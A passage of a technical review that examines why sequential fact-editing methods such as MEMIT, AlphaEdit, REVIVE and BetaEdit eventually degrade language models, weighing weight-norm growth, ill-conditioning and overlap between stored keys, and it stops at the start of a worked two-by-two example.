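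Since κ̂ = ‖W‖‖W̃₁₁⁻¹‖, dividing κ̂ by ‖W‖ leaves ‖W̃₁₁⁻¹‖, which equals 1/s, where s is the smallest singular value of W̃₁₁. The first term of the bound is therefore ‖E₁₁‖/s, which does not contain the largest singular value of W. The second term depends only on ‖E₁₂‖/s. The third splits into ‖E₁₂‖‖v‖g(v)/(s²‖k‖) and ‖E₁₂‖‖E₂₁‖/s², so ‖W‖ cancels there too.

For the matrices in question, the third term is actually zero. They have more columns than rows, and Ma and colleagues assume that they have full rank, so W can produce every possible output. That makes both g(v) and E₂₁ zero. (The proof in the appendix has E₂₁ in one place where the theorem has E₁₂, but the term vanishes either way.) The whole bound reduces to

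‖k̃ − k‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ ‖E₁₁‖/s + ‖E₁₂‖/√(s² + ‖E₁₂‖²)

Only a larger update or a smaller s can raise it.

Two matrices with the same condition number can therefore differ greatly in how easily an edit disturbs them. The earlier matrix, with 4 and 3 on its diagonal, has a κ of 1.3. Raising the 4 to 400 increases κ to 133, and so does lowering the 3 to 0.03. An edit of size 0.3 leaves s at 2.7 or more in both the original matrix and the one with 400, so the key has to move by at most 0.3/2.7, or 11%. In the matrix with 0.03, an edit of that size could cancel the second direction, and then no key would return the old value. The edited Llama 2 matrices resemble the one with 400.

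The second theorem also does not depend on the largest singular value. It amounts to s ≥ σ_min − ‖E₁₁‖, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W, and it applies only if ‖E₁₁‖ is less than σ_min. Ma and colleagues checked that individual updates were much smaller than ‖W‖, but ‖W‖ is the largest singular value, so this is a far weaker condition than the theorem requires.

If the smallest singular value has barely changed, the bound for the 201st edit can be much higher than the bound for the first only if the 201st edit is larger. MEMIT's later edits do seem to have been larger. The largest singular value of the accumulated update rose from 23 after 100 edits to 935 after 200, so the largest singular values of the individual updates in between must have averaged at least 9. The first ten updates combined reached only 7.5. The bound probably rose because the updates grew, as the norm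 explanation would predict.

Conditioning could matter more for the total change since the original model, because s then belongs to only one block of the edited matrix and can fall even when the smallest singular value of the whole matrix does not. Measuring that block would show whether s fell.

### A calculation that the model never performs

The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so a high bound allows a large shift but does not imply that one occurred. And it describes the inverse problem of finding the key for a given value, whereas the model only multiplies a key by W to get a value.

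One could restate the bound in the forward direction. If a key contains only directions that W uses, then ‖Wk‖ is at least σ_min‖k‖, so the relative change in its value satisfies

‖ΔWk‖ / ‖Wk‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖/σ_min = κ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

This version also seems to depend on κ, but once again the largest singular value cancels.

Real keys also have components in directions that W maps to zero. The theorem leaves these components out because it uses only the shortest key for each value. Suppose W is the single row (1, 0) and the model's actual key is (2, 5), which gives the value 2. The shortest key with that value is (2, 0). Editing W to (1, 0.1) changes the shortest key for the value 2 by about 10%, as the bound allows. But the value for the actual key rises from 2 to 2.5, a change of 25%, and with (2, 50) as the key it would rise to 7. The condition number κ does not reflect this damage, because it is 1 for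 any single-row matrix and so stays the same after the edit.

### Rotations that fix both the norm and the condition number

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, a team that overlaps with PRUNE's, found a way to keep κ exactly constant. Their method, MOSE, adds nothing to W. It multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection:

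W_n = R_nW_(n−1)

The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ has the singular values in Σ and the directions in U and V. Multiplying by R gives RW = (RU)ΣVᵀ. The columns of RU are still perpendicular and of length 1, so RW has the same singular values as W. The Frobenius norm and κ depend only on those values, so they don't change.

To choose R, MOSE adapts MEMIT's compromise between old and new facts. It looks for the orthogonal matrix that minimizes

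λ‖RWK_0 − WK_0‖² + ‖RWK_1 − V_1‖²

If the matrix A is √λWK_0 and WK_1 side by side, and B is √λWK_0 and V_1 side by side, the objective is ‖RA − B‖². Since R does not change the size of A, minimizing this means lining up RA with B as well as possible. This is a classical problem, and its solution is R = PQᵀ, where PSQᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ.

Xu and colleagues found that 98.9% of MOSE's edits worked after 4,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3, compared with 90.2% of AlphaEdit's. With MOSE, 89.7% of unrelated answers stayed the same, compared with 78.3% with AlphaEdit. Across their experiments, models edited with MOSE kept about 96% of their general ability. Results evidently depend a good deal on the set-up, since 79% of PRUNE's edits worked in this comparison, whereas PRUNE collapsed after 400 edits in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*.

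MOSE holds both the norm and κ fixed, so we cannot tell from its success which of them matters. Its rotation also preserves the length of every value, since ‖RWk‖ = ‖Wk‖, so the edited matrix cannot produce the ever longer outputs behind importance hacking. The rotation preserves the angles between values too. MOSE also differs from its rivals in where it edits. It picks a layer for each fact and changes the two neighbouring layers as well, and it did worst in an ablation test that used one predetermined layer instead.

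Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that a stable norm and κ are not enough to protect a model. To illustrate the principle, they multiplied a matrix in Llama 3 by a series of random orthogonal matrices, and the norm and κ stayed constant. They reported only those two numbers, but a random rotation sends every value in an unrelated direction, so later layers would almost certainly be unable to use the output. The first term of MOSE's objective, which favours rotations that leave ordinary values nearly where they were, must therefore help protect the model.

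### General ability in the leading singular directions

The condition number reduces thousands of singular values to a single ratio and contains no information about directions. Zhang and colleagues studied which directions matter for a model's performance. They wrote each matrix as a sum of components σ_iu_iv_iᵀ. Each component multiplies the part of the input along v_i by σ_i and outputs the result along u_i. They define the energy of a set of components as the sum of its singular values. When they rebuilt feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 from only the leading components that hold 5% of the energy, the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks.

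This percentage is difficult to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do. Most of these tasks have two possible answers. If the intact model were right 80% of the time on such tasks, a model that guessed would recover 62.5% of that accuracy. The rebuilt model still did much better than collapsed models, which score close to zero because they often fail to give a valid answer.

Their second experiment is more informative. They divided the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the energy. For each group they generated a random change to the matrix that affected only that group's input directions, and scaled all the changes to the same Frobenius norm. Changes to the directions with the top 20% of the energy sharply reduced general ability, while changes to those with the bottom 30% had little or no effect. Because all the changes were the same size, this is direct evidence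 that size alone does not determine the damage.

It is less clear why the leading directions are so sensitive. If a change has norm ε and acts on m input directions, it disturbs the value for a key k by an average squared length of

(ε²/m) Σ(v_jᵀk)²

where the sum runs over the m directions. The disturbance is thus greatest where ordinary keys have large components. This is what the matrix C measures, and ROME and MEMIT already use C to steer edits away from heavily used directions. The leading directions might be sensitive just because ordinary text uses them most.

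A companion experiment counts against that explanation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with groups of output directions and saw similar trends. If those changes were spread evenly over all the inputs, the average squared length of the disturbance would be the same for every group, however the keys were distributed, so the difference between groups would have to come from how later layers respond to particular outputs. However, the leading groups contain fewer directions, so the same disturbance is more concentrated there.

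### Directions that turn away or fall behind

To see what happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues followed the leading directions through their 20 rounds of 100 MEMIT edits. After each round they rebuilt the original and the edited matrix from the components with the top 10% of the energy, which gives Ŵ_0 and Ŵ_n. They then computed the cosine similarity

⟨Ŵ_n, Ŵ_0⟩ / (‖Ŵ_n‖‖Ŵ_0‖)

This measure is 1 when the two have the same shape and 0 when they have nothing in common. Individual singular vectors gradually turned away from their original directions and were almost perpendicular to them by round 20.

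The timing only partly fits the claim that this damage causes collapse. Edit scores and general ability deteriorated rapidly after round 10, but the similarity measure stayed high until about round 15 and then dropped sharply. That drop cannot have caused the earlier decline. The gradual turning of individual vectors might have caused it, especially if the model is as sensitive to small changes in these directions as the perturbation test suggests.

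Both measures also have a weakness, because they compare the leading components of the edited matrix with those of the original, and an edit can change which components lead without damaging the old ones. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 4, 3 and 0.1, and edits raise the 0.1 to 50. The matrix still multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 3. But its leading direction is now the third axis, which is perpendicular to the old one, so the similarity between the leading components is zero.

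Something similar could well happen during editing. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, the accumulated MEMIT update had a singular value of 935 after 200 edits, large enough to dominate the matrix. The sharp drop after round 15 might therefore have occurred when new components overtook the original ones, which would make it another sign of norm growth. One could check this by measuring how much editing changes the matrix's outputs for the original leading directions, relative to their original size, ‖(W_n − W_0)v_j‖ / σ_j. In the example, this ratio is zero for the first two directions, even though they appear to rotate.

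### Filtering edits out of the leading directions

Zhang and colleagues turned their explanation into a method called REVIVE, which filters the updates of any other editor. It finds the smallest number r of leading components that hold a chosen share of the energy, 10% in the main experiments. With their output directions in U_r and their input directions in V_r, the filtered update is

ΔW_safe = (I − U_rU_rᵀ) ΔW (I − V_rV_rᵀ)

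This removes every part of the update that acts on a protected input direction or produces output along a protected output direction. The edited matrix therefore still maps each protected v_j exactly to σ_ju_j. PRUNE instead shrinks large changes without changing their directions.

These are the results on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits in batches of 100:

| Method | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighborhood | zsRE efficacy |
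|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |
| RECT | 54.9 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| with REVIVE | 80.0 | 63.1 | 84.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 | 90.6 |
| with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 | 93.4 |

REVIVE also preserved about 86% of the model's GLUE performance on average. Without it, MEMIT and RECT had reduced GLUE scores almost to zero by 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000.

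These are large improvements, but they do not isolate the effect of direction. With REVIVE, 10,000 edits raised the norm only from 106 to 163 in the GPT-J layer where it grew about 200-fold under plain MEMIT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to protecting the leading directions. But the filter also makes each update smaller and could interrupt the feedback between larger weights and larger targets. The model might keep working because its norm stayed low, regardless of which directions the filter removed. A useful control would be to remove an equally large part of each update from other directions.

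Some damage remains on the neighborhood test, where the unedited Llama 3 scored 89.7 and MEMIT with REVIVE scored more than 27 points lower, even though the filter shielded the leading directions from every update. The remaining damage to neighbouring facts probably comes from changes in the directions that REVIVE leaves open to editing.

### Neurons spread evenly over a sphere

A few months before REVIVE, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, had arrived at a similar filter by a different route. They treat each row of W as a neuron, scale it to length 1 so that it becomes a point on a sphere, and measure how evenly the points are spread. Their measure, hyperspherical energy, is

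Σ ‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖^(−s), summed over all pairs of different rows

where ŵ_i is the scaled row and s is a positive number. The energy is high when many rows point in similar directions. In runs of 5,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 with six methods, falling edit scores coincided with rapid changes in this energy. AlphaEdit lasted longest and kept the energy steadiest.

They also prove a lower bound of (ΔHE/K)² on the change in the values of stored facts, where ΔHE is the change in energy and K depends on the original matrix. This is more useful than PRUNE's upper bound in one respect, because a large change in energy guarantees some disturbance. But the proof assumes that the stored keys are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the changes are small, which is unlikely to hold near a collapse. It also applies the energy formula to the unscaled rows instead of the scaled ones.

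Constant energy doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe either. Multiplying W by ten changes every output but leaves the energy the same, because the rows keep their directions. MOSE's rotations preserve the norm and κ but can change the energy, because they mix the rows together. For example, rotating the matrix with 4 and 3 on its diagonal by 45 degrees reduces the angle between its rows from 90 degrees to about 74.

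The resulting method, SPHERE, finds the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are the leading input directions of W, and removes or weakens the part of each update that acts on them. At full strength, this is the input half of REVIVE's filter. After 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, adding SPHERE to AlphaEdit raised efficacy from 4.4 to 52.9, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. The model also kept its original scores on four general tasks, but its specificity fell from 18.1 before editing to 5.0. Because the two filters overlap so much, SPHERE's success supports protecting the leading directions, but it does not show that hyperspherical energy is what matters.

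### Fragile directions in the hidden states

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the weakness at the other end of the range, in directions with very small singular values. They analyse a model's hidden representations rather than its weights. They put one layer's representations of a set of inputs side by side in a matrix, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values. In layer 5 of the unedited Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these ranged from 194 down to about 0.0000034, a condition number of 57 million. The condition number was above 4 million in every layer they listed.

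The typical size of a representation along direction k is σ_k/√n. If an edit changes it by c_k along that direction, the relative change is

R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

The same absolute change is therefore much larger in relative terms in a direction with a small σ_k. After 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes were in these directions. Even a single edit often raised R_k above 1 in many directions, so the change exceeded the normal signal there.

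This does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the singular directions of the representations are not those of the weights. Ren and colleagues also found that the dominant directions stayed more stable early in sequential editing. But a large R_k need not mean much damage. A change of 0.001 in a direction whose typical size is 0.000001 gives an R_k of 1,000 but barely alters the representation as a whole. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that R_k measures relative fragility, not importance. Explaining collapse this way would also require showing that later layers depend on such faint signals.

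Their measurements are also a problem for the simplest form of the conditioning argument. The unedited Llama 3.1 works normally even though its representations have condition numbers in the millions, so high condition numbers there are evidently not enough to disable a model.

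## The case that overlapping representations cause the damage

A third explanation concerns the keys that enter the edited matrix, rather than the matrix's norm or singular values. A model probably stores far more facts than a matrix has dimensions, so the keys have to overlap, and an edit meant for one key also changes the values for others. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, call this overlap "the fundamental reason" that long series of edits fail.

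### More items than dimensions

Three-dimensional space has room for three perpendicular directions, so a network can give each of three items its own direction and retrieve any one without picking up the others. To hold six, it has to use directions that overlap. The best arrangement puts them along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Any two of these lines meet at about 63 degrees, so retrieving one item also picks up about 45% of any other. Researchers call this way of storing more items than there are dimensions superposition.

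Interference is much weaker in high dimensions. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. Llama 3's keys have 14,336 coordinates, so random keys would typically overlap by less than 1%. Such a space can hold many more than 14,336 items with little overlap between any two, but small overlaps could still add up over thousands of edits.

### What a series of edits does to an untouched fact

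As ROME's formula showed, each edit adds a multiple of its residual to the value for every other key. For edit i, with key k_i and residual δ_i, the multiple that reaches key k_j is

p(k_i, k_j) = (k_iᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k_iᵀC⁻¹k_i)

The overlap coefficient p is the share of the change made for k_i that also reaches k_j. Since W_n is W_0 plus all the updates, the total change in the value for an untouched key after n edits is

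(W_n − W_0)k_j = Σ p(k_i, k_j) δ_i, summed over i = 1, …, n

For a fact inserted at step j, only later edits count, so the sum starts at j + 1. The oldest edits therefore receive the most interference.

The role of C becomes clearer after a change of coordinates called whitening, which replaces each key k with z = C^(−1/2)k. Ordinary text uses every direction of the whitened space equally, because E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix. The coefficient becomes

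p(k_i, k_j) = z_iᵀz_j / ‖z_i‖² = (‖z_j‖ / ‖z_i‖) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two whitened keys. Take the earlier example of C = diag(100, 1), and the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1). They look almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so editing one has no effect on the other.

If all the whitened keys were perpendicular, every term in the sum would be zero, so no edit would disturb another fact, however long the residuals were. But a space cannot contain more perpendicular keys than it has dimensions. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing without side effects is impossible as long as facts are in superposition.

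### Overlap in eleven models

To measure the overlap, Hu and colleagues chose 128 CounterFact facts that all their models complete correctly. They took the key at the last token of each subject, estimated C from Wikipedia, and computed p for every pair, giving a 128×128 matrix for each layer. They did this for three GPT-2 models, three Pythia models, two sizes of Llama 2, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

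Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most coefficients were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails, so a few pairs overlapped far more than would be expected under a normal distribution. Within each family, larger models had a sharper peak at zero, which Hu and colleagues interpret as weaker superposition. Later layers had a flatter peak than early ones.

The heavy tails are the most informative of these results, because whitening alone guarantees that most overlaps are small. For a given key z_i and other keys drawn from ordinary text, the average of (z_iᵀz_j)² is ‖z_i‖², so the average of p² is 1/‖z_i‖². Since ‖z_i‖² averages d, the number of coordinates in a key, a typical overlap is about 1/√d however the model arranges its facts. Keys have more coordinates in larger models, with 3,072 in GPT2-Small and 16,384 in GPT-J, and this difference by itself would lower a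 typical overlap from 0.018 to 0.008. Keys taken only from subjects could overlap more than this, and that excess would be the evidence of crowding.

Kurtosis, which Hu and colleagues use to measure the trend, is also poorly suited to it. It describes how heavy the tails are relative to the overall spread, so it does not change if every overlap becomes ten times larger. If one pair in 100 has an overlap of 1 and the rest have none, the kurtosis is about 98. It is still about 98 if that pair's overlap is 0.1, although the interference is ten times weaker. The mean squared overlap would be a better measure.

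Rare strong overlaps can cause much of the interference. *TANSAR* (2026) simulated keys that shared one weak direction and were divided into 64 topics, with similar keys within each topic. The mean absolute overlap was only 0.047, but the mean squared interference was 4.2 to 4.5 times as high as for random keys. The proportions in the simulation imply that about 40% of this interference came from the 1 in 64 pairs that shared a topic.

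### Mayakovsky, Bukovsky and the last token

The most striking pairs come from layer 0, the first layer. In GPT2-Small, 98% of the change from an edit to the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky would carry over to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and 87% would carry over in the other direction, because Bukovsky's whitened key is about 6% longer. In GPT-J the overlap is 1.00 in both directions. Hu and colleagues infer that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer would change Bukovsky's too. They also found an overlap of 1.00 between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", and they take such pairs as evidence that the model treats related facts alike.

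A simpler explanation is that the subjects end in the same token. GPT-J runs each layer's attention module and feed-forward block in parallel, so the feed-forward key in layer 0 depends only on the current token. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" both end in "1", and the two Russian surnames very probably end in the same token, so the keys would be identical regardless of what information the model stores about the subjects.

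This also explains an abrupt drop in GPT-J's list of the strongest overlaps. The first fourteen entries (seven pairs, each counted both ways) have a coefficient of 1.00, and the next, between "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000", has 0.13. GPT-J's vocabulary has separate tokens for "2000" with and without a leading space. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger model's ability to make finer distinctions.

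Editing methods do not usually change layer 0. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where attention has already combined the last token with the rest of the name. The overlap that matters for editing is in those layers, and the examples from layer 0 are a poor guide to it.

### Overlap as the fundamental reason

In the formula, interference requires overlap by definition, since p is the share of an edit that reaches another key. Interference also depends on the residuals, and the formula gives no reason to consider either factor more fundamental.

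Overlap alone cannot explain why forgetting speeds up under ROME. ROME edits one layer, and the keys depend only on what comes before the edited matrix, so the keys, C and every coefficient p stay the same throughout a run. If the thousandth edit harms a typical fact more than the first did, the residuals must have become longer (as they may when the norm grows) or more alike.

Hu and colleagues also did not test whether overlap predicts which facts a model forgets or which models fail first. In their one editing experiment, reported in an appendix, they applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly, and the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it had forgotten them. This confirms that editing damages other facts, but weight-norm growth, ill-conditioning or interference could each explain the result. They could have checked whether the model forgot the facts with the largest summed overlap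 first.

A comparison between two models is weak evidence against the claim. If larger models have less superposition, they should withstand more edits. But in Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli's experiments, GPT2-XL withstood almost three times as many MEMIT edits as GPT-J, which is four times its size. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in other ways and Hu and colleagues did not measure GPT2-XL.

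### Linear or square-root growth

Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly and tends towards infinity. Whether it does depends on how the terms in the sum combine. Write p_i for p(k_i, k_j) and S_n for the total change in the value for k_j. Its mean squared length is

E‖S_n‖² = Σ E[p_i²‖δ_i‖²] + Σ E[p_i p_l δ_iᵀδ_l]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different edits i and l. If the terms p_iδ_i are independent and average zero, the second sum vanishes. With residuals of fixed length D and a mean squared overlap of q², the first sum is nq²D², so the interference grows like √n, as the distance covered in a random walk does.

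If the terms instead have a nonzero average, a vector m, then

E‖S_n‖² = n s² + n²‖m‖²

where s² is the variance of a single term. The second part is the square of a steady drift of length n‖m‖, which overtakes the random part after s²/‖m‖² edits. Suppose that D is 1, q is 0.01, and the average term has a length of 0.001:

| Edits | Random part | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1 |
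| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |

After 10,000 edits, the random part is as long as one intended change, and the drift is ten times as long.

When overlaps and residuals are unrelated, m is the average overlap times the average residual. Linear growth then requires the edited keys to share a direction with k_j and the residuals to share a direction with one another. Hu and colleagues' finding that the overlaps centre on zero therefore supports √n growth better than it supports their own claim. But it doesn't rule out linear growth, because an average overlap of 0.001 would be too small to see next to the spread, and individual keys can have a nonzero average overlap even if the overall average is zero. Overlaps and residuals may also be related. For example, if several edits change Russian writers' native language to French, the keys and the residuals will both be similar.

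Whitening makes a large shared direction less likely. Because E[zzᵀ] is the identity, the mean of the whitened keys has a length of at most 1, while the squared length of a whitened key averages d. The average overlap between ordinary keys is therefore at most about 1/d. Even if all the residuals were the same, the drift would need about d edits, or roughly 14,000 in Llama 3, to exceed the random part. This limit does not apply to a direction that subjects share but most other tokens lack, because C describes ordinary text and not just subjects.

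*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) derives a square-root law for fine-tuning. In its model, the random part of the change in an old fact's score has a standard deviation of at most a constant times √(Σρ²), where ρ is the overlap between the old fact's key and each new one. If the mean squared overlap is fixed, this bound grows like √n, where n is the number of new facts. The proof assumes that every new fact has a different answer. Repeated answers, which occur in the paper's experiments, make the constant larger.

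### Evidence for a shared direction

Fine-tuning is the clearest example of steady drift. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, modelled each fact's key as a mixture of a direction shared by all keys and a direction specific to that fact. If the shared part has weight α, any two keys overlap by about α, so learning new facts moves every old representation by −α times the average error on the new ones. The contributions from the fact-specific parts vary in sign and largely cancel.

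They tested this on OLMo 2 1B by fine-tuning it on facts about invented people. Recall of old CounterFact facts fell before the model had learned almost any of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. Subtracting the strongest singular component from the update to each weight matrix undid most of the initial fall, while subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same norm had no effect. Most of the early forgetting therefore came from one direction per matrix, and the model still stored the old facts it had stopped recalling.

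Locate-then-edit methods should be less prone to this. Gradient descent on a single linear layer changes the weights along k itself, but ROME and MEMIT change them along C⁻¹k, which gives less weight to directions that are prominent in ordinary text. The study shows that a shared direction can dominate forgetting, but it does not show that this happens in edited models.

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) looked for both kinds of overlap in edited models. It defines the noise on an edited fact as the squared length of the change that all edits make to its value, minus the squared length of the change intended for it. Expanding this gives terms like those above, each with two overlap coefficients and a product δ_iᵀδ_l. On GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit had much smaller overlap coefficients than MEMIT and kept more of its edits, but it still degraded. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3, edit success fell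 sharply once the average noise passed a certain level. This result does not show whether overlap or norm growth was the cause, because longer residuals also raise the noise.

Their method, DeltaEdit, keeps AlphaEdit's treatment of the keys and changes the residuals. When earlier edits have an unusually large effect on the value for a new key, it makes the new residual perpendicular to the main directions of the earlier ones. This removes most of the products δ_iᵀδ_l and much of the linear growth they cause. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the new answer was the top prediction for 93.9% of edits, compared with 77.1% for AlphaEdit. On zsRE the two methods were almost level, at 94.9% and 94.5%. Cao and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on zsRE to its answers being less similar to one another, which fits the idea that residuals do the most harm when they share a direction.

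DeltaEdit may not work for much longer sequences of edits. Llama 3's values have 4,096 coordinates, and the method sets aside at most three quarters of them, or 3,072, for earlier edits, which is almost exactly the number of edits in the test. *O-Edit* (2024), which also tries to reduce interference between successive edits, found that good results required a smaller total update, but that this was not enough because the choice of directions also mattered.

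### Leakage from AlphaEdit's null space

If overlap with stored facts causes the damage, restricting edits to directions that don't overlap with those facts should prevent it. AlphaEdit is meant to do this, but models edited with it also collapse. Either the explanation is wrong or AlphaEdit doesn't fully prevent the overlap.

Liu and colleagues show in *BetaEdit* that AlphaEdit does not fully confine its edits. They defined knowledge leakage as ‖(W_n − W_0)K_0‖, the total change in the values for a sample of stored keys, and tracked it over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. With perfect confinement, leakage would stay at zero. Their curves show that AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often higher than MEMIT's, whether or not the editor protected the keys of earlier edits.

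The reason is AlphaEdit's cutoff. Its null space (the set of directions that the stored keys are supposed to leave free) includes every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.02 in these experiments, although K_0K_0ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues equal to zero. For an update Δ confined to these directions,

‖ΔK_0‖² = trace(Δ K_0K_0ᵀ Δᵀ) ≤ 0.02‖Δ‖²

The leakage can thus be up to 0.14 times the norm of the total change. It is small while the change is small, but norm growth can make it large. AlphaEdit also treats all permitted directions alike, whether the eigenvalue is 0.019 or 0.00001, while MEMIT still penalizes changes that disturb stored keys. This could explain why AlphaEdit leaks more than MEMIT, even though it was designed to prevent leakage.

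The remedy in BetaEdit is to put MEMIT's penalty back. With P as the projection onto the permitted directions, it minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K_1 − V_1‖² + λ_1‖(W + ΔP)K_0 − WK_0‖²

plus a small penalty on the size of the update. It also protects the keys of earlier edits in two ways. It adds them to the penalty, and it recomputes P after every 1,000 edits so that directions used by those keys no longer count as free. The next table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was the top prediction. The researchers inserted one fact at a time, and all three methods protected earlier keys.

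| Method | Llama 3 8B, 5,000 edits | 10,000 | Qwen3 4B, 5,000 edits | 10,000 | GPT-J, 5,000 edits | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1 | 0 | 85.3 | 0 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 73.2 | 90.3 | 78.5 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

On Llama 3 and Qwen3, MEMIT lasted longer than AlphaEdit, as the leakage account predicts. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT and almost as well as BetaEdit, so the approximate null space does more harm in some models than in others.

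Leakage does not explain all of the damage on Llama 3 either. When Liu and colleagues removed the leakage penalty, the model had collapsed by 5,000 edits, with an efficacy of zero. But it had also collapsed by then when they kept the penalty and stopped updating the projection P. That version still included the keys of earlier edits in its penalty, as MEMIT did, and MEMIT uses no projection but had not caused a collapse by 5,000 edits. One possible reason is that a fixed projection forces all the edits into the same limited set of directions, where they are more likely to overlap. Protecting stored facts in this way may therefore increase interference among new ones.

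In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) had several parties edit copies of GPT2-XL with AlphaEdit and then merged the results. An existing merging rule leaked up to 14% of the combined update, measured by norm, outside the permitted directions. With 5,000 facts split among ten parties, the neighborhood score was 60.2, against 64.4 when one editor inserted them all. A corrected rule removed the leakage and restored the neighborhood score. Leakage on this scale evidently damages related facts, but a four-point loss is far from a collapse. The faulty merge also lowered efficacy from 97.1 to 79.7, which Sugawara and Okada trace to a separate distortion within the permitted directions.

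### Experiments that increase the overlap

A more direct test is to make the keys overlap more and see whether the model fails sooner. Liu and colleagues did this when they moved the edit from the last token of the subject to the last token of the prompt. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys should be much more alike. These are the results for Llama 3 after only 300 edits:

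| Position of the edit | Efficacy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of prompt | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| with earlier keys protected | 54.7 | 49.5 |
| Last token of subject | 79.7 | 57.0 |
| with earlier keys protected | 96.8 | 60.1 |

After 2,000 edits, the model had collapsed in every case except the last, where efficacy was still 95.6. This is good evidence that overlap makes the model collapse sooner, and the evidence includes a loss of general ability. But the two positions differ in more than overlap. Meng and colleagues chose the subject's last token based on their tracing experiments, and edits elsewhere may need longer residuals.

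The effect on individual facts is easier to establish. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to make just two edits to GPT-J. When both edits concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects were different. The formula predicts this, because with p close to 1 the second edit adds almost all its residual to the value for the first. *AnyEdit++* (2026) describes a similar problem with long passages, where neighbouring fixed-length chunks often have very similar keys in Llama 3.1 8B, so later chunks overwrite earlier ones.

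Overlap may predict where damage falls less well when edits are large. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) studied edits that erase knowledge from three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters. The order of the edits mattered more when their targets overlapped more, and the remaining knowledge drifted further with each edit. Damage tended to fall mainly on closely related knowledge, but this pattern did not hold when the edits were 2.4 times as large in relative terms.

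The most systematic test is again a fine-tuning experiment. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. They created two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of the recombined names with pieces of identifiers. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representations of each set were to those of real cities.

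| Invented names | Cosine with real cities | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rose steadily with overlap, even though the number of facts and the training procedure stayed the same. With a million facts, the model lost 39 points for recombined names and no more than 4 for identifiers. The type of answer hardly mattered, as forgetting was about the same whether the places belonged to real countries, invented ones or random labels.

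These cosines come from the hidden states in the last layer, without whitening, so they are not the coefficient p. Still, the experiment measured overlap beforehand and used it to predict forgetting, which *Knowledge in Superposition* did not do. It also suggests a limit to the explanation, because overlap made the model forget a large share of what it knew about real places but did not make it collapse. Even after a million facts with strongly overlapping names, the model had learned every new fact and still answered at least 90% of the known questions in its training data correctly.

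## Whether norm, conditioning and interference are separate causes

The three explanations are hard to tell apart because the quantities behind them usually rise together. When Xu and colleagues edited Llama 3, ROME and MEMIT greatly increased both the norm and the condition number κ of the edited matrix, while RECT and AlphaEdit, which do less damage, increased both by less. So a correlation between the damage and any one quantity is weak evidence that the quantity causes it. But each quantity can change without the others, which can be checked by hand on a small matrix.

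### A two-by-two example

This example is the author's own. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The model has stored one fact, with key (1, 0) and value (1, 0).

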